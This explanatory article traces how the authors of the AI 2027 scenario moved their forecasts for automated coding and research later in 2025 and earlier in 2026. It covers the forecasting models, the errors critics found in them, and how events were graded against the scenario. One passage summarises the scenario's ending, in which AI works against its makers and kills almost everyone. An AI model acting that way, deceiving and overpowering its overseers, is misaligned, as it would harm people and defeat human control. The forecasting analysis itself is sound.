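# How forecasters revise published predictions of fully automated AI research

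## What did AI 2027 predict, and what counts as revising it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing AI research without human help. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its timeline as a scenario forecast, a dated story of one possible future, written to be concrete enough to check. In the story, AI takes over coding and then research at a leading AI company during 2027, and by December it is far beyond human ability. During 2025, the authors moved their own forecasts later. From April 2026 they moved them earlier, and in November 2026 they again expected fully automated AI research in 2027. Much of the later confusion about these revisions arose because their forecast in April 2025 was not exactly 2027.

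AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text of AI 2027 to make it engaging, reviewed the earlier scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He thought it got the general course right, although Kokotajlo had predicted US limits on chip exports to China for mid-2024 and they came in late 2022, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda never appeared. Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he had written a first draft early in 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked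 out the forecasts of computing power and security.

### The story in order

The scenario begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often get it wrong. By late 2025 OpenBrain, an invented American company, is building the largest data centres in the world and training its AI mainly to help with AI research. In early 2026, AI assistants help OpenBrain make algorithmic progress (getting more ability out of the same computing power) 50% faster than it would without them. China's government responds in mid-2026 by pooling its companies' research. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of OpenBrain's best model.

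In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, a new model called Agent-3 fully automates coding in March 2027. OpenBrain, the fictional company that builds it, runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples. The company keeps its human engineers because Agent-3 is still weak at research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. By August, AI matches the best human researchers at research taste too, and superintelligence arrives in December.

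The story then splits into two endings, depending on how a committee of company and government officials, having seen signs that the AI is working against its makers, votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and, with some luck, ends up with AI that shares its makers' aims. *AI 2027* includes figures throughout so that its predictions could be graded, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) began grading them ten months after publication in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

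The numerical reasoning is in supplements to the story. One of these, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that coding is fully automated in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training does not grow. It then estimates the length of takeoff, the forecasters' term for the period from full automation of coding or research to AI far beyond human ability.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median estimate, given March 2027 | 80% range |
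|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | (assumed) | (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best human researchers) | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Artificial superintelligence (vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task) | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

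Even assuming the starting date, the authors' middle estimate for superintelligence was four months later than the story's date, and their range extended past the end of the century.

### Automated coding is not automated research

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder (SC) as an AI system that a company can use, with 5% of its computing power, to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. For example, a company with 100 research engineers would be able to run 3,000 agents, each taking one working day to finish a task that takes the best engineer 30.

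In December 2025 the group switched to a somewhat easier headline milestone, the automated coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an AC as existing once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company above would have an AC if it would choose its AI with no engineers over its 100 engineers with no AI, whether or not the AI is 30 times faster than any engineer.

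Neither milestone means that AI can do research. Kokotajlo and Lifland divided research into implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) and selecting experiments (generating ideas, ranking them and interpreting results). They guessed that an SC would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research overall only about fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to work out what to try next. For example, if half of a project's time goes to coding and half to waiting and thinking, eliminating the coding time only doubles the pace.

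A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI, if it could use only one. It would decide which experiments were worth the computing power, write the code, interpret the results and choose what to do next. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder (SC) would already be a SAR or very nearly one. Otherwise, they expected that getting from SC to SAR would take humans alone about four years. They put 30% on the obstacle being a scientific problem, perhaps because a test suite can score code but nothing comparable can score a research idea. In their simulation, the median time fell to about four months because the AI would speed up its own development. Much of the forecast depends on the size of that speed-up. If AI only doubled the pace, the same four years of work would take two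 years.

Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, whereas a SAR might still be poor at some kinds, such as tax law. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact test: the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The AI 2027 forecasters generally use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean TED-AI.

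Two measurements help track the distance to these milestones. One is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, meaning it completed about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person that long. If that figure doubles every four months, it reaches two hours after a year. Nobody knows how long the time horizon must be to reach each milestone. For an SC, Lifland's median guess was 10 years on METR's kind of task, while Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the same forecast, guessed six weeks, a roughly eightyfold difference.

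Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. An engineer who finishes in one week what would take two without AI has an uplift of 2. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift at the leading companies was 2, and he expected it to be roughly 20 by the time of an AC. AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress, is smaller. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, researchers become 50% more productive, but algorithmic progress speeds up by only 15% because computing power is limited. They took algorithmic progress to be about half of all AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power, so overall progress would speed up by about 7%.

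### Mode, median and final view

Suppose a forecaster spreads the chances for some milestone like this:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival | 10% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 32% |
| Running total | 10% | 35% | 50% | 60% | 68% | 100% |

The forecaster gives the milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, the modal (single most likely) year, and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, the median date. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed to the right, meaning the milestone could arrive decades later than expected but only a little earlier.

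If ten percentage points of probability then move from 2028 to the years after 2030, the mode stays at 2027 and the median moves one year, to the end of 2029. Comparing the old mode with the new median would wrongly suggest a two-year delay. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland objected that the Guardian, the Independent and others had made a similar mistake by comparing the old modal year with the result of running a new model on median parameters. A single run with every input at its median can give a noticeably different result from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

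An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's final view, after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. For example, Lifland's two models in April 2025 gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder (SC). His all-things-considered median was 2030, because he put some weight on the framework being poor or missing important factors.

### What the authors believed in April 2025

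Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, mainly because he was persuaded by an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. This first revision of the AI 2027 forecast came two months before publication. At publication, he gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

The AI 2027 scenario kept its dates. Alexander said at the launch that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and that it "would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly told AXRP that moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

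Lifland's AGI median was 2031. Jurkovic expected an SC in 2028, and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. Alexander suggested reading the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. (In the made-up distribution above, with each year's chance spread evenly over its months, the one-in-five point falls in late May 2027.) The title gave only the mode, which has since drawn criticism. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to its front page explaining that its authors' medians had been somewhat longer.

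These numbers are the standard for judging the forecast. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, gave about a 60% chance that 2027 would end without AGI. If AGI arrived in 2028 or 2029, that would be near the middle of what he expected and earlier than Lifland expected.

### Four things that get called a revision

Forecasters can change a published date because they have learned something about the world, as clearly happened in the November 2026 update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's new estimate of how fast Anthropic was advancing to infer that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model from less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4%. The forecasters all now thought a SAR was likely to arrive in 2027.

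Forecasters may also revise a prediction because they have corrected their model, even if nothing else has changed. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did, and the group attributed more of its change of view to better modelling than to new evidence. One programming error in the old model had shifted its forecast by about nine months. Such a correction is a reason to trust the earlier forecast less, but it isn't evidence that AI progress has slowed.

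Dates also move when the forecaster changes the definition or the conditions. An AC is easier to reach than an SC, so replacing SC with AC brings the date forward even if nobody has changed their mind. The definition of a SAR also changed, though the name stayed the same. The April 2025 version had to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the best human researchers, and the AI Futures Project dropped both requirements that December. The blog Planned Obsolescence warns that for someone whose timeline is a few years long, a different definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median. Its own test for full automation of AI research is that firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow the company's progress by less than 25%. A company could prefer its AI to the best human researchers, and so have a SAR, but still fail this test because losing its staff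 would slow it much more.

Since August 2026, the AI 2027 team's forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any government slowdown. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the team had previously been unclear about this and that its members had made different assumptions. The "2027" forecast of November 2026 is therefore not quite the same claim as that of April 2025, because it uses a lower bar for SAR and assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

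Finally, the median can move just because time passes. If 2026 ends without the milestone, the made-up forecaster removes the 10% assigned to that year and scales up the remaining probabilities, which moves the median from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2029. If 2027 also passes without the milestone, the median moves to December 2030. It was three years away at the start of 2026 and is still almost three years away at the start of 2028, although the forecaster's views about how AI develops haven't changed. A forecaster can also change their mind without moving the median. If the forecaster still gave the end of 2028 as the median in January 2028, they would have raised the probability of arrival during that year from 23%, which the original distribution implies at that point, to 50%.

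## Why did the AI 2027 authors move their dates later in 2025?

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about two and a half years later, and Eli Lifland moved his about three and a half years later. Lifland and outside critics had found errors in the models behind the April forecasts. In the replacement model, AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. AI progress in 2025 also looked somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier again, as AI began to speed up research by more than they had expected.

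The AI Futures Project has published a record of both medians:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Main reason | Lifland's AGI median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | Argument behind the "benchmarks and gaps" model | 2031 | Two models, plus an allowance for their flaws |
| July 2025 | | | 2033 | Corrections to the models, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Discussion with Ryan Greenblatt | | |
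| November 2025 | 2030 | Events slower than the scenario | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The new model | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |

The group treats a forecast that names only a year as meaning the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's largest revision came in August, when he added a year and a half. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had just lengthened his timeline after OpenAI released GPT-5. Lifland added two years in July and another two in November, citing changes to the forecasting models both times.

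### Extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models for the April forecast to estimate when a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The forecaster then chooses how long the time horizon must be for an SC and how quickly it doubles. Lifland's medians were 10 years for the required horizon and 4.5 months for the doubling time. The latter was a compromise between METR's seven-month trend since 2019 and a faster 3.5-month trend since 2024 that was based on only a few AI systems.

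Lifland and Jurkovic then made three adjustments. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder (SC). They subtracted about one month because companies have better AI internally than they have released. They also shortened the whole period because they expected AI to help with the research. In Lifland's version, algorithmic progress runs at about 1.1 times its 2024 pace at the start and 8.5 times by the time an SC arrives. His version applies no such speedup to growth in computing power, the other half of AI progress.

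The simulation draws most of these inputs at random from the forecaster's range, calculates an arrival date and repeats this thousands of times. With Lifland's ranges, half of the runs reached an SC by August 2027, and the middle 80% of runs reached one between October 2025 and 2039.

### Why the growth curve matters so much

The time horizon has to double about 16 times to get from 15 minutes to 10 years of work, or 20,000 hours. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes just over six years, until spring 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling would then take 4.5 months, the second about four, and the sixteenth less than one, so all 16 would take about three years, until spring 2028.

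He gave another 45% to a constant doubling time and 10% to doublings that each take 10% longer than the last. The table below applies those three growth curves to three possible requirements, before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research. Jurkovic's median requirement was six weeks, and the top of Lifland's 80% range was 1,200 years.

| Time horizon needed | Doublings | Months if each takes 10% less time | Months at a constant 4.5 each | Months if each takes 10% more time |
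|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 9.9 | 29 | 45 | 71 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 41 | 104 | 365 |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon required for an SC has little effect on the predicted date. Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 delays the date by only four months, compared with 31 months if the doubling time is constant. The delay is small because the doubling times, starting at 4.5 months, never add up to more than 45 months, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite. A forecaster who accepts this curve will therefore predict an SC before 2029 with almost any requirement, even before counting AI's help with research.

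There is some reason to expect acceleration. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argued that people manage very long projects by splitting them into stages, checking progress and changing the plan. An AI that has learned to do this for a one-year project may need few new skills for a much longer one, whereas going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks means learning many separate skills.

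The group later added a second argument, that time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if an AI is ever to beat the best human coders on tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no length at which it started to fail, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. METR's researchers have made the same argument.

In comments on an AI Futures Project post, a physicist objected that any real system is finite. The physicist added that an AI would already be superhuman at about 10 years, since few engineers spend more time than that writing software in their careers. Kokotajlo still defended the accelerating curve but agreed that it was reasonable to combine a constant doubling time with a lower requirement. The choice may also matter less than it seems, because in the table, constant doubling with a six-week requirement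 takes 45 months, only eight months more than accelerating growth with a 10-year requirement.

The April model's assumption about when the acceleration starts is weaker. The argument from infinite time horizons implies only that growth in time horizons must speed up eventually, but the model applied the speed-up from the first doubling, at 15 minutes. Lifland later wrote that he expected the speed-up to become substantial only once AI could handle tasks lasting weeks or months.

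### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks such as writing a script to train a model or making existing code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. The forecasters estimated when AI would score 1.5, roughly the score they expected from the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores gave a date in 2026. Lifland's own 80% range was September 2025 to January 2031.

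An AI with that score would still be far from an SC. Benchmark tasks are short and self-contained and come with automatic scoring, while engineers at AI companies work for months in enormous codebases, often with only a vague idea of what the result should look like. The forecasters listed these differences and estimated how many months each would take to overcome at the 2024 pace of progress:

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
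|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Matching an SC's cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

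The simulation adds up the gaps, shortens the total to reflect AI's growing help with research, and subtracts the lead that internal models have over public ones. The medians were December 2028 for Lifland, October 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch, the forecasting firm. In *superhuman coding in ai 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz explained his firm's later date by pointing to differing views of what it would take to develop superhuman coding. The difference is clearest in the third row of the table, where FutureSearch expected AI to take three times as long as Lifland did to learn to work without tests or clear instructions.

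Almost all of these numbers are judgements. RE-Bench gives some evidence about the starting point, but nobody had measured how long AI takes to progress from well-specified tasks to vague ones. Splitting the problem into gaps at least shows where forecasters disagree, unlike a single required time horizon of 10 years or six weeks.

### Errors in the April models

Lifland revised both models on 7 May 2025, at first without announcing it, after suggestions from a reader named Peter Johnson. The median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, which moved the median 13 months later in the first model and eight months later in the second. Lifland now assumed that each doubling of total research effort to date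 brings the same amount of progress, so going from one million hours of research to two million would achieve as much as going from two million to four million.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the models. AI Futures Project replied in a comment and later in full, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). The group rejected most of the criticisms but paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes.

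The most consequential mistake was in how the code interpolated the multiplier for AI's help with research, which starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed (the multiplier minus 1) from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the full multiplier and got 3.06. With computing power growing at its usual rate, this made overall AI progress at that point about twice as fast as in 2024, instead of about 1.4 times as fast. The error became obvious when titotal ran the calculation backwards in time and got multipliers below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down.

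Fixing this error alone delayed the median by nine months. Together with the May changes, it moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group called the change substantial but normal for such a young field, and pointed out that 30% was still a serious possibility. Both points are fair, but readers who relied on the original median had a date more than two years earlier than the group's later estimate.

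### What the group conceded and what it rejected

titotal's main target was the accelerating growth curve. Because the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, the model would predict an SC at nearly the same date if AI's current time horizon were 15 nanoseconds. The group replied that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI would be at an earlier and slower part of the curve.

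This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but it does not show that the curve is right. titotal had also drawn several curves that fit METR's past measurements but lead to very different futures, and the group agreed with that criticism. It conceded that it had not developed its case for acceleration enough when it published the model, and that one argument in a footnote was wrong. It still concluded from the conceptual arguments that it should have given acceleration more than a 45% chance, because it considered the measurements too few and too noisy to be strong evidence either way.

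A second complaint concerned a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed the time horizon climbing steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland had run out of time to use a real simulation, so instead of plotting either model's output, he drew a simplified curve in which each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier than the last. The group later found a coding error that made the curve rise too fast during 2025. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had both shared versions of the graph when new OpenAI models landed close to the curve, although Kokotajlo had added that it was much too early to tell.

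The group apologised for the graph but argued that it had understated the case for short timelines. A typical simulation that reached an SC in March 2027 had a lower time horizon in 2025 than the published curve showed, so the OpenAI results would have looked even more impressive compared with that simulation. That may be true, but readers could not have known it, because they were judging new results against the wrong curve.

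titotal also found inconsistencies in benchmarks and gaps. The write-up displayed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and these differed considerably from the curve. The group accepted that the text was unclear and amended it, while defending the use of judgement. It also accepted that the model shortened the doubling time after AI mastered RE-Bench even in runs where the doubling time was supposed to stay constant. On the broader complaint that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, it basically agreed, blamed time pressure and dropped the step from its next model.

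The technical dispute between titotal and Lifland reflected a deeper disagreement about what such models are for. titotal thought nobody should base major decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid guessing when AGI will arrive, since even a decision about whether to spend years at law school depends on it. He thought a flawed model plus intuition was better than intuition alone. That is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give the result. Lifland himself had settled on a later date in April 2025 than either of his models gave.

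### The study that found a slowdown

Lifland's other reason for moving his median in July 2025 was "downlift", the opposite of uplift. METR had just published a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

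The result mattered because both timeline models assumed that AI would speed up research well before a superhuman coder (SC) arrived. If the AI of early 2025 was slowing skilled programmers down, that speedup had barely begun. The developers' mistaken impressions also cast doubt on the forecasters' estimates of current uplift, which were based largely on similar impressions.

But the trial covered a small group, working with early-2025 tools on code they already knew thoroughly. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to do some tasks without AI and left them out of the experiment. Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimate of a twofold coding uplift also pointed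 to a real gain. The slowdown in the original trial was a reasonable ground for caution in July 2025, but this later evidence weakened it.

### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both timeline models and its separate takeoff model with the AI Futures Model. The new model's simulation starts in 2012, so the group could compare the early years with what happened. The group admitted that a similar check on the April model would have exposed the interpolation error.

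In the first of the model's three stages, AI automates coding. The model measures AI's ability by effective compute, the amount of computing power a developer would need to train an equally good AI with the methods of a fixed reference year. Effective compute rises when companies use more chips or find better algorithms. The forecaster extends the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) needs. Lifland set the required time horizon at about 125 years on tasks like METR's.

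Before an AC exists, AI takes over a growing share of coding, which helps companies run experiments and find better algorithms sooner. The work that people still do limits the gain. If AI does 80% of the coding instantly, coding goes only five times faster. In the AI Futures Model, this limit is slightly weaker because extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage on another.

The second stage runs from an AC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI's research taste improves during this stage, so the company learns more from each experiment. In the third stage, from a SAR to superintelligence, AI does the research and further improves its own taste. Progress keeps accelerating if these improvements outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and otherwise it slows down.

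The group attributed a significant part of the new model's three-to-five-year delay to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. Early speed-ups compound in these models because they bring forward the better AI that causes the next speed-up, and this compounding magnified the error in the April code.

The group had also changed its assumptions about time horizons. Lifland's median doubling time rose from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, and his median estimate of how much shorter each doubling is than the last fell from 10% to 8%. In the simple calculation used above, with a 10-year requirement and no help from AI, these two changes extend the wait from 37 months to about 53. The group also gave accelerating growth a higher chance and switched from an SC to the less demanding AC, both of which favored earlier dates.

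Lifland adjusted the model's output, putting an AC about a year and a half later and AGI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out AI's help with designing chips and its effects on the wider economy. Kokotajlo wrote that the results clashed with his sense of where AI was heading, but that he was "mostly just going with what the model says rather than my intuitions".

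### How far one input can move the date

The new model still depends heavily on the growth curve. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa found that one of the model's 33 inputs, the doubling difficulty growth factor, could by itself move the predicted AC date from 2028 to 2049. This factor is the ratio of the effort needed for each doubling of the time horizon to the effort needed for the previous one. A value of 1 means steady exponential growth, and 0.9 means that each doubling takes 10% less effort. The 21-year range is more than four times the three-to-five-year revision.

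There was little evidence for any particular value of the factor. Lifland had tried to estimate it from his own programming experience. Comparing the step from one-hour to four-hour tasks with the step from one-week to four-week tasks implied about 0.93. Comparing the step from one-week to four-week tasks with the step from one-year to four-year tasks implied about 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after a little over five years with a factor of 0.93, but after only 15 months with a factor of 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

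Kwa suspects that time horizons are too loosely defined to pin this number down. METR's tasks take people at most about 30 hours, so a 125-year time horizon is far beyond anything METR has measured. He would rather estimate directly how much of AI research has already been automated and how quickly that share is growing. He built his own model this way, with eight inputs and no time horizons, and its median date for 99% automation is late 2032. This is within a few years of the AI Futures Model's result, which is mildly reassuring because the two models use different methods. But he described his inputs as educated guesses and took some of them from other forecasters' models, so the two results aren't independent.

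Another year of data would not necessarily narrow the range. The AI Futures Project told a reader that signs of fast progress would probably make its forecasters more confident, but signs of slow progress might make them less confident. Growth in computing power and in the number of researchers is likely to slow later, which spreads the remaining probability over many more years.

### Better models or slower events?

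Most of Lifland's change came from modelling. Corrections to the time-horizon model moved its median 27 months later, from August 2027 to November 2029, without any new information about what AI could do. In November 2025, he moved his forecast to 2035 because of early results from the AI Futures Model. The only evidence that clearly came from outside the modelling was of downlift, where AI tools slow people's work, and he did not say how much of his two-year change in July it accounted for.

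Kokotajlo relied more on events than Lifland did. His August change followed a discussion with someone who was reacting to recent AI progress, and in November he wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". If a year given without a month again means the middle of that year, these two changes added about two years to his median. The last half-year came with the new model. The overall judgement that modelling mattered more than new evidence therefore fits Lifland's revisions better than Kokotajlo's.

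The evidence from 2025 was ambiguous. GPT-5, released on 7 August, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes, up from 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measured from Claude's release on 24 February, the implied doubling time is about seven months, in line with METR's long-term trend. Counting instead from the publication of the April forecasting model, the AI Futures Project calculated about four months, though the dates imply a little over five. The result could therefore support either the slow trend or something close to what Lifland had assumed in April. The group said that such data was not the main reason it had lengthened its doubling time.

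The assumption about early speed-ups proved more important. It was a large part of why Lifland moved his forecast for full automation of coding into the 2030s in December 2025. In November 2026, with coding still not fully automated, the forecasters concluded that AI was already speeding up progress more than they had assumed, and they moved their dates earlier again, towards 2027.

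## How can one tell whether events are running behind a scenario?

*AI 2027* gave dates and numbers for many of its predictions, so readers can compare when AI reached a given level in reality with when it did so in the scenario. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo use such comparisons to estimate a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, where 1 means on schedule. Their estimate was about 0.65 for 2025 and had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9 by August 2026. These figures depend heavily on which predictions the graders count. They also mostly cover the part of the scenario before AI takes over AI research, so they give only indirect evidence about when that will happen.

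### Calculating the pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a four-step method. The forecaster writes a detailed story of the future, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match. The third step requires a judgement that a speed multiplier can't replace. If investors had abandoned AI in 2025 and the companies had stopped building data centres, events would no longer have been following the scenario, and it would make little sense to say they were moving at 30% of its pace.

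Company valuations give a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so events moved at about 33% of the scenario's pace. This estimate is rough because it counts whole months over a short period. Depending on the exact days, anything from about 30% to 50% would fit. Lifland later gave the group's own figure as 44%.

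The method compares times because comparing the values themselves can be badly misleading. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI fixes real bugs in open-source software, the best score was 72% when the scenario was published in April 2025. The authors predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Dividing 74.5 by 85 gives 88%, which overstates progress because it counts the 72 points AI had already reached at publication. The score had risen by only 2.5 of the 13 points the authors expected. If the scenario's scores rise in a straight line, they reach 74.5% after about a fifth of the time, so the pace is about 0.2.

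For time horizons, the graders also have to choose a curve to compare with. METR's 80% time horizons were moving at 0.66 times the pace of the AI 2027 website's original curve, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027.

The choice of curve matters even more for later dates. For the end of 2026, that run of the old model gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. A path that the group built by hand in its newer model, to match the scenario's speed, gives about a year, which is 17 times as long, or four more doublings. At four months per doubling, the two curves are 16 months apart, although both are supposed to represent the same scenario.

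### Three gradings in 2026

The February 2026 grading used data up to the end of 2025. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, with OpenAI bringing in about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. SWE-bench scores, valuations and the speedup AI gave to software research were behind the scenario.

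Combining these results takes another judgement, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to combine the predictions within each category and then average the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, and they reported roughly 65%. They explained that they were mostly unsure how capable an AI could be built with a given amount of computing power, so they did not want computing power to dominate the result. Their reason is sensible, but using the median of all 15 would have given a headline figure almost 20 points higher.

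In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data put the pace at "more like 75%". This figure is an average since April 2025, so the rise from 65% implies much faster progress in 2026. At 65%, events moved through just under six months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025. At 75%, they moved through just over 11 months of it in the 15 months to July 2026. The difference is more than five months of the scenario in the first half of 2026, a pace of about 90%. This calculation assumes that the two gradings used comparable metrics.

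When the AI Futures Project published a fuller regrading in August, it put the pace of events at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on the choice of metrics and the method of averaging. By then it had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power because they were old. It had also stopped grading the computing power of the scenario's Chinese company, for lack of data. Dropping SWE-bench, one of the worst results, raises the average, while dropping computing power, one of the better ones, may lower it. The group did not publish a figure for a fixed set of metrics, so it is hard to say how much of the rise since February, if any, reflects faster progress.

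### Turning a pace into a date

In the story, AI fully automates coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Dividing 23 months by the actual pace of events, as a fraction of the story's pace, gives a new estimate. At 65% of the story's pace, the milestone would arrive about 35 months after publication, and at 75%, about 31 months after. The authors' own conversions give earlier dates because they count only 21 months, from publication to the beginning of 2027.

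| Pace | Counting to March 2027 | Counting to the start of 2027, as the authors do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | June 2028 | March 2028 |
| 65% | March 2028 | December 2027 |
| 70% | December 2027 | October 2027 |
| 75% | October 2027 | August 2027 |
| 90% | May 2027 | March 2027 |

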